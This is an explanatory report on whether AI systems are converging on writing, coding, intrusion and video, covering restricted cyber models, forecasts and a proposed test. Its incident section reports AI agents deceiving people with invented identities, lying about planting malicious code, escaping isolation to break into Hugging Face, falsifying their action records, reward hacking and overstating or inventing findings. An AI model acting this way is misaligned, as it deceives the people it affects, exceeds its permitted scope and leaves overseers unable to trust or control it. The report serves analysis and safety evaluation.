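
### OpenAI drops Sora

OpenAI closed the app for Sora, its video generator, in April 2026 and stopped offering the model to developers in September. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI dropped both along with other "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity, while xAI and Google continued to work on video.

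Computing power is scarce, and a chip generating video can't run a coding agent at the same time. If businesses pay more for the coding agent, closing Sora makes sense even if it works well and is still improving. According to the article's title, OpenAI has since considered bringing Sora back, which it would be unlikely to do if it had decided that video generation was a technical dead end.

### Cyber models and restricted access

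Developers have a different reason to keep intrusion separate, which is that a customer could use it to cause serious harm. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work such as reviewing code, while Daybreak Red adds specialist cyber models for authorised attacks on test systems.

OpenAI made one of these specialists, GPT-5.6-Cyber, by giving a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extra training for security work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of advanced cyber requests, compared with 1.5% for Sol with its normal safeguards and 2% for Sol through Daybreak Blue.

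That gap mostly reflects refusals rather than ability. OpenAI designed the specialist to refuse fewer such requests, and Sol might have been able to complete many of the requests it refused. To compare abilities, testers need to remove the refusals from both models.

OpenAI says that its newer specialist, GPT-6 Cyber, "outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). In a test of finding website flaws, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra found 32%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

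Published scores on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks in a controlled environment, show how specialists and general models compare over time:

| Model | Type | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Specialist | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Specialist | 48.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 54.8% |

The general model GPT-6 Astra scored ten points higher than the previous generation's cyber specialist and six points lower than the specialist of its own generation. Extra cyber training therefore seems to help, but a better general model may help more. However, the scores come from different companies' announcements, and the companies may have used different harnesses. Astra's score would also understate its ability if it refused some tasks.

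Google built Carbon for cybersecurity as well as general engineering, so its lead over both specialists is less informative than it looks. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* adds that the tests ran without Carbon's usual safeguards. As with AISI's results for the Astra models, the public can use the same model but not all of its capabilities.

These restrictions can completely hide a model's intrusion skill. On RemoteExploitBench, another cyber test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused all of them, even through Daybreak Blue. Yet Astra completed the Zero Energy simulation in AISI's tests. A model that the public knows only for reports and code may therefore also be able to break into networks.

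When developers combine skills in one model, the most dangerous skill can delay the release of all the others. Google first offered Carbon to security professionals in its Fairwind programme while it tested the safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). Paying subscribers got access on 10 November, 13 days after the announcement. Customers who only wanted better spreadsheets had to wait for the cyber tests, and film-makers would have had to wait too if Carbon had also been Google's video model.

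Some of the people the restrictions are meant to serve also dislike them. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, some security researchers feel Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers, who can remove the safeguards from models with published weights.

### Many services or one learner

This mixed record is relevant to an older dispute about what advanced AI will look like. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that it would probably be many specialised services rather than one agent that does everything.

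Drexler divides AI development into tasks such as collecting data, designing a model and testing it. As AI takes over these tasks, building a new service becomes faster and cheaper. People can then have a service built for each job, and the collection can eventually cover every job, including building new services. Together, the services would be as capable as a single superintelligent agent, so there would be little need to build one.

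He also separates the ability to learn from the ability to perform. A translation service may have learned from a huge range of texts and need broad knowledge of the world, but its job is only to translate. Services with limited jobs should be easier to test and control than an agent with broad goals.

The opposing view is that one general learner will win. Skills may transfer, so practice at code also improves reasoning about data. One network is simpler to maintain than dozens and doesn't lose information when work passes between systems. Each improvement to it benefits every skill at once, whereas a company with many services has to improve each one separately.

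People who hold this view often cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a particular field. But companies can use the same general method to train separate networks for video and for language, so Sutton's argument doesn't show that one network must do both.

For text, the evidence favours a general learner. The same models now write reports, write code and break into networks, OpenAI has stopped releasing Codex versions, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the previous specialist cyber model. *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Josh Woodward, the Google executive in charge of the Gemini app, said he had seen signs of one modality improving another. Woodward has access to evidence that outsiders lack, but he was promoting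 a new model. The training experiments suggest that images gain more from text than text gains from images.

Video fits Drexler's picture better, because the leading video models are mostly separate from the models that write reports, and an agent can call a video model when it needs a clip. Specialist cyber models with their own access rules also resemble the services he describes.

Some of the evidence fits both views. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised service, from a general learner. Newsbricks reports that Carbon can divide a project among several copies of itself, each with its own task. This resembles a collection of services, except that every copy has the same weights. Both sides may therefore be partly right, with developers building specialised services from general models.

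Most of these observations are also business decisions, which are weak evidence about what is technically possible. OpenAI would have had good reason to close Sora whether or not GPT-6 Astra could have learned to make video. Google and OpenAI probably know much the same about how to train such models, yet in 2026 Google expanded its video models while OpenAI withdrew. Their different customers and shares of the available chips could explain this even if their technology is the same.

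A decision to combine skills can mislead in the same way, because a company might merge two models to save money even if both skills get slightly worse. But a working combined model at least shows that the combination is possible, whereas the lack of one could only mean that nobody has found it worth paying for. Rho-1 and ERNIE 5.0 are therefore stronger evidence on this question than Sora's closure. Better evidence against combining would come from a company that trained one frontier model on both language and video, with enough computing power, and published results showing that it was worse than two separate models.

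## Incidents in which one agent combined several skills

Incident reports show which skills agents have used together outside benchmarks, sometimes for purposes that nobody intended. The best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 combined coding, intrusion and some form of writing, but there is much less evidence for video.

### A spying campaign through a coding agent

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

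The operators chose the targets and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. Several copies of Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, moved through networks, sorted the stolen data by intelligence value and wrote up the results. People approved the start of each attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to steal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate partly on the number and speed of requests, so the figure reflects the volume of work more than its importance. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, but the operator used those minutes to decide whether to attack.

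Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the campaign was. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports objections that agents couldn't yet do multi-step tasks without human input and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old tools.

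The first objection no longer holds in general, because the Astra models have since completed a whole simulated attack on their own. It may still have been right about the models of September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that month, had an 80% time horizon of only 16 minutes on AISI's intrusion tasks. Anthropic partly concedes the second objection, since it found that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. The new part was having one model choose the next step, run the tools and interpret the results. Outsiders can't check how well this worked, because Anthropic didn't name the victims.

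Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators used Claude's write-ups to decide what to approve, so they had to check them first. Poor reporting made the intrusions less efficient, an effect that separate tests of writing and intrusion would not show.

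By August 2026, this way of working had spread to criminals and lone activists, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A Russian espionage group used AI to run deceptive email campaigns, modify its own software and work inside victims' networks. In another case, one person got into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable service from the stolen data. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful.

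### An agent with invented supporters

In July 2026, an agent in an AISI test combined coding and attempted intrusion with persuasion, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

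An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. After a member of the public identified the malware, the agent claimed it had included the malicious part by accident. According to The Record, it then arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look independent. The maintainer rejected the code.

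AISI's set-up contributed to this behaviour. The instructions didn't rule out deceiving people, and in some runs a mistake led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the right instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

This is the clearest case of one agent using research, code and persuasive writing in a single attack, but the attack failed. In the experiments described earlier, AI models changed people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders did, but those participants were discussing policy, whereas the maintainer could inspect the code. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped them.

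AISI's counts show how unevenly the behaviour was spread across models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) isn't the chance that a new Mythos 5 agent would behave this way. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used public messages and accounts that one agent had left. A single agent also took most of the actions, in one sustained effort.

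AISI doesn't know when the agent realised that it was dealing with real people, or whether it fully did. This matters a lot for judging the model's willingness to deceive, but much less for judging its skills, because it wrote the same code and messages either way. AISI has found no resulting harm and was planning an independent review by METR. AISI declined interviews with Scientific American, so most of what is known comes from AISI's own account.

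### Coordination among 1,200 agents

Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. No person directed the attack; an unreleased research model carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

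The agents organised the attack in writing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks.

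These messages are weak evidence of report-writing skill, because they were mostly compressed notes for other agents and a client would have found many of them unreadable. They were good enough to divide up the work, though agents also ignored requests and got in each other's way. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But it also says it's hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

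The research model had the skills for coding, intrusion and coordination, but the attack took hundreds of agents with different roles. A test of a single agent could therefore underestimate what many copies of the same model can do together.

The agents showed much less judgement than technical skill. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, and many agents already had an answer it would have accepted, so the attack couldn't improve their scores.

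Most of the agents involved were stuck. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with solvable tasks might have behaved quite differently.

OpenAI's investigation gives some support to the earlier conjecture that coding practice can teach intrusion by accident. One agent was asked to recreate a software package, but it exploited a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI thinks these rewards may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods later, but it hasn't shown that they made the model better at intrusion.

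OpenAI staff had noticed some of the message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant that activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

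This incident has had more outside scrutiny than the other two. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

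There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI models to read it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records. The falsifications METR found were only small tests, but it couldn't rule out more sophisticated tampering.

The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The findings would help show whether developers can train a model to code without also encouraging it to break into systems.

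### Synthetic media

None of these three incidents involved generated video. The best evidence on synthetic media comes from a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, which Anthropic calls GTG-54006. One person wrote a program that prompted Claude for batches, each containing 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. Claude produced about 100 batches, with at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions in total.

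Claude can't generate images, so Anthropic says other AI models "probably" made the pictures. The operation then turned the material into audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos for YouTube. A person therefore connected separate tools, and no single AI system ran the whole process. Anthropic doesn't identify the tools that made the pictures and sound. Some of the videos may have been still pictures with narration, which are much easier to make than lifelike footage.

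The person had little need for an agent. Every batch followed the same steps, and an ordinary program can repeat them more cheaply and predictably than a model that decides what to do next. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could have run the operation.

Matching videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Another operation, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. AI evidently made the material in both operations much cheaper to produce, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified got little response.

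None of these incidents is a confirmed case of one agent that wrote, broke into a network and made video, but that doesn't prove it has never happened. Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so if an agent used Claude for an intrusion and another company's model for a video, Anthropic might see only the intrusion. The agents in the AISI and OpenAI tests also had no obvious use for video, so the fact that they made none doesn't show that they couldn't have called a video model.

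### How often and how reliably

One well-documented case can prove that a combination of skills is possible. Estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many times people or agents could have combined the skills, including the times when they didn't try or nobody noticed.

Anthropic's largest set of cases covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concluded that "orchestration", or how well someone links the steps of an attack, now separates high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does. This suggests that combining skills matters, but the sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it may leave out careful attackers and can't show what share of all users combine skills.

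The detailed case studies are even less typical, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. This could make combining skills look more common or more successful than it is. But attackers who escaped detection may have been more successful than those who were caught, which would have the opposite effect.

Success rates from different cases aren't comparable. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of about 30 organisations, while the lone operator got into at least 14 of 42. The lone operator's higher success rate may be due to easier targets or a newer model. Neither figure separates the model's contribution from the person's.

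Cyber ranges give success rates, but they usually have no people for an agent to persuade. AISI could add a simulated software project with its own maintainers and no internet access, and start every run from a clean copy so that accounts left by one agent don't affect the next run. It could then count how often agents tried to deceive the maintainers and how often they succeeded.

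## Forecasts and measurable signs of progress

Forecasters have tried for years to predict when AI will become general, but their dates depend heavily on how they define "general". The two forecasts with the clearest definitions don't cover whether one system can write reports, write code, break into networks and make video.

### The Metaculus question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus to predict when someone will announce a system that meets four conditions. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier version of the question, lists them:

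- The system reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a program and try to tell which is which. The standard is that of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, a reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
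- It matches a student at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American admissions test. It must work from images of the pages and have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all of this. To count as unified, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or describe its progress while it plays the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialist programs joined together. It is stricter than counting a whole product as one system but looser than requiring one set of weights. For example, a language model that received a running commentary from a separate game-playing model might describe the game well enough to pass.

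A system could also be unified without being very broad. A developer could train one language model further on each of the four tasks, and the same weights would handle all of them, but the model might be no better at anything else.

The list includes none of the four skills in this comparison. The Turing test requires conversation but not a report with sources and data, and nothing on the list requires coding or breaking into networks. The exam and the game require a system to interpret images but not to produce them. A model that outputs only text could therefore meet every condition, since it can write its game moves as commands.

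The Metaculus community's median date has moved both earlier and later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that it once stood at January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020. That date passed without a qualifying system. At the end of August 2025, the median was 19 April 2027. By 20 June 2026, it had moved 14 months later, to 23 June 2028. On 26 October 2026, it was earlier again, at 3 September 2027, with about 1,800 forecasters taking part. GPT-6 Astra came out between the June and October readings, which may explain part of the change.

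In October, the middle half of the distribution ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The first date had already passed, so the community gave more than a 25% chance that a qualifying system had already been announced. This can make sense because the question resolves to the date when a developer first described the system publicly, even if judges decide later that it qualifies. Some forecasters may also have left old predictions in place. The median is partly a guess about when someone will choose to run four rather dated tests on a new model.

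### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much harder standard and gives a much later date. The institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The comparison uses human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if AI makes professionals better.

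In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but expected it in 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it isn't the year when experts think AGI becomes more likely than not. For a forecaster who gave all the median answers, the chance of AGI would be 20% by 2039, 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it would pass 50% between 2050 and 2065.

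This definition covers all four skills, because writers, programmers, security testers and video editors do mainly non-physical work. But it also covers every other office job, so a system that was excellent at all four skills and poor at tax accounting wouldn't qualify. The definition also has no criterion for what counts as one system, so a product that sends each request to a different model might qualify.

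Asking when panelists will agree that the technology has arrived avoids an argument about which test should decide, but they could recognize it well after it arrives. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error connected with a similar kind of question, which asked forecasters to predict the panel's own answers.

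The two medians are 23 years apart, but both could be right because they forecast different milestones. A text-only model could meet the Metaculus criteria in 2027 without being able to make video. Another system could do all four jobs well in 2030 even if AGI, as the panel defines it, were still decades away.

### How forecasters have done

The panel's short-term forecasts have been too cautious. When its spring survey opened, the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating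 progress.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar conclusion about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd includes his own March 2025 forecasts among the failures. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

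This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in coding scores, but a weaker reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier by the same amount, because that date depends on every non-physical occupation, including those whose work is hard to score.

Some forecasts are too vague to help. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), discusses the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its latest edition makes nine predictions for the next 12 months, and the last is "AGI 2027", with no definition. The report grades its own predictions each year, and of the previous ten it counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. If a prediction has several conditions, the report grades it on all of them, not just the easiest. That is a sensible rule for claims about breadth, but it can't be applied to "AGI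 2027", which states no conditions.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026, according to Inc. Russia. The change followed a series of scientific results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped produce. The proof had passed independent technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute had not officially recognised it. Such a proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability but little evidence that the same model could make a video.

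At the other extreme, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", a system that could take over the coding at an AI company. Lee reports his date as 2028. This target is clearer than "AGI", but it covers only coding, one of the four skills.

### Seven signs

A more direct approach is to decide in advance which results would show that the skills are converging. The table lists seven such results and where each stood in December 2026. A model card is the summary a developer publishes with a model.

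| Sign | Present reading | Threshold | What would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model's card lists text, code and video as outputs | No, although ERNIE 5.0 and Rho-1 output both text and video | A developer's leading text model also makes video without calling another model | Developers try combined models and return to separate ones |
| One model is near the top in coding, cyber ranges and video | GPT-6 Astra is strong at the first two but makes no video | The same weights are in the leading group on independent tests of all three | Combined models stay well behind dedicated video models |
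| Learning to make video doesn't harm language | Effects are close to zero in small networks, mostly with still images | Matched frontier-scale models do equally well on code and reports | The harm grows as networks get larger |
| Practice at one skill improves another | Text helps image generation, with little benefit in return | Practice at one of the four skills helps another more than unrelated practice does | No benefit even in large, broadly trained models |
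| End-to-end models beat pipelines on long jobs | A small lead on single image edits | A lead on jobs with dozens of linked outputs, given equal data and budgets | Pipelines do as well or better on long jobs |
| The general factor extends to video | Unknown | A correlation of at least 0.5 between video and text scores, across 30 or more models | A correlation near zero in a sample of that size |
| One agent completes a joint task | No such test, but a best score of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index | Every part passes in at least 80% of runs | Agents pass the parts separately but rarely together |

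These thresholds are judgements, and other researchers might reasonably choose different ones. Setting them before the results arrive is more important than which ones are chosen, because otherwise an enthusiast can call any new video feature a breakthrough and a sceptic can always ask for one more skill.

A single release could change the first sign overnight. That sign is also the easiest to misinterpret, because companies combine or separate skills for business reasons too. The card should be read together with the results on coding, cyber ranges and video.

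For video, "near the top" could mean within 50 Elo points of the leader, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 43% in votes against it. For intrusion, it could mean completing the hardest range that any model has completed. Testers would also have to record the exact version and confirm that no fallback model took over, since one name can cover several sets of weights.

Testing whether video harms language is more expensive because it takes several training runs. Two runs with the same data can end with slightly different scores because they start from different random weights. If a language score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across such runs, the difference between one run with video and one without has a standard error of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 points. A real loss of one point could then easily be mistaken for chance. Four runs of each kind would reduce the standard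 error to about 0.35 points.

Companies are unlikely to train eight frontier models to answer this question, but one could train matched pairs at several smaller sizes and check whether the gap shrinks or widens as the networks grow. A steadily shrinking gap would be encouraging, though it wouldn't prove what happens at the largest size.

A large general factor may not extend to video, so the threshold in the table applies to the correlation between video scores and text scores. The correlation should hold after researchers control for model size and release date.

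The sample also has to be large enough. A correlation of 0.5 measured on eight models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be negative. With 30 models, the interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. Nobody has both kinds of score for 30 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, covers video generation and software in separate sections, each with its own benchmarks.

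### A harmless joint task

A joint test could have an agent clean up after an attack that is already over, rather than carry one out.

Suppose the testers invent a parcel-delivery company and build a small simulated network for it, with no connection to the internet. They write a flaw into the company's booking software and run a scripted break-in that uses it. They then stop the simulation and give the agent the system logs, the software's code and a short request from the company's director. The agent has to do four things within one budget:

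1. Find out what happened. The testers ask 20 factual questions, such as when the break-in began and how many customer records the intruder copied, and compare the answers with their own record.
2. Repair the software. Hidden tests check that the flaw has gone and that customers can still book deliveries.
3. Write a report for the director. Security professionals decide whether a client would accept it, and check its claims against the record.
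4. Make a two-minute training video for the staff. People without technical knowledge watch it and take a short quiz, and their scores are compared with those of people who watched a professional's video.

The testers should also list every date, number and name that appears in both the report and the video. If the number of records the intruder copied is 4,000 in the report and 40,000 in the video, the run fails, even if viewers liked the video.

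The flaw exists only in invented software, so a successful repair wouldn't help anyone attack a real company. But the task doesn't measure intrusion, because an agent that can explain a break-in may not be able to carry one out. To measure that, the testers would also have to run the same version of the model on a cyber range.

Testers could compare designs by giving the task to a single multimodal model, a language model that calls a video model, and a team of people. If the second system produces good reports but poor videos, the testers can swap in a better video model and run the task again. A higher score would suggest that the first video model was the weak part. If the score stays the same, the language model may be giving the video model poor instructions.

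One success would prove little about reliability. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 80% of the time, the testers would need 14 successes in 14 runs, or 21 in 22. Each run should use a new scenario, because an agent could reuse answers from one it had already seen. With 30 viewers for each video, 22 runs would need 660 people, so this test would be far slower and more expensive than a coding benchmark. The testers could save money by showing people only the videos from runs that had passed the other parts.

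A forecasting platform could then ask when an independent tester will report that one set of weights, without calling another model, passed every part in at least 80% of runs. A second question could allow the agent to call other models. The gap between the two median dates would show how long forecasters expect pipelines of several models to stay ahead of a single model.

### Why an average misleads

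Suppose a system scores 0.9 for the investigation, 0.9 for the code, 0.9 for the report and 0 for the video. Its average is

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 4 = 0.675

That looks like a fairly good result on the whole job, but the company has no video. Two other ways of combining the scores make this obvious. The minimum is simply the lowest score, which is 0. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root:

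(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0)^(1/4) = 0

The two measures behave differently when the weakest score isn't zero:

| Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.675 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.678 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The even system in the last row has the highest minimum score, but the uneven one above it still has a higher geometric mean. Which measure is better depends on the job. A client who needs all four parts may prefer the even system, but one who can hire someone to fix the video may not.

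If the four scores are independent success rates, their geometric mean is the fourth root of the chance that every part of a job succeeds. The system with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would complete the whole job about 22% of the time. If a strict grader halves every system's video score, the ranking stays the same because every geometric mean falls by the same proportion.

The geometric mean changes too much near zero. In the first two rows, the video score rises by only one hundredth, which could be a grading error, but the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 0.29. The minimum doesn't have this problem, but it ignores every improvement outside the weakest skill. It also compares scales that may have little in common, since 0.6 from a panel of viewers isn't necessarily the same standard as 0.6 from software tests. The best solution is to publish all four scores, the minimum, and the share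 of runs in which every part passed.

### False signs

Product menus are a common but nearly worthless sign of convergence, because the reports, code and video they offer may come from different models. The developer's technical documentation is a better guide, because it usually lists what each model can output.

A selected demonstration can make an unreliable system look dependable. If a model produces a usable result in only 10% of attempts, a developer who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one. The demonstration still shows that the result is possible, which is useful to know if nobody has done it before. To judge reliability, a reader needs to know how many attempts the developer made, or see how the model handles requests that someone else chose.

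Scores also depend on who designed the harness. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that are easy for people, went from unsolvable to solved in six months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with its standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Customers may well use those features, and the higher score isn't fraudulent, but it isn't comparable with another company's score from the standard harness.

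A low score can mislead for the same reason. Help Net Security reports that AISI said a better harness, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve on the cyber-range results.

Saturated benchmarks make it too easy to be near the top. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, to reach 96.5% before 2027. A company could claim its model is among the best at coding, intrusion and video by choosing three tests on which most models do well. To prevent this, testers should use only benchmarks on which the leading models still fail many of the tasks.

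Announcements that AGI has arrived need the same care. In Forrester's scheme, the first of four stages is "competent" AGI, which works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. A model that only writes code could reach that stage, though the category may be useful to businesses deciding what to buy.
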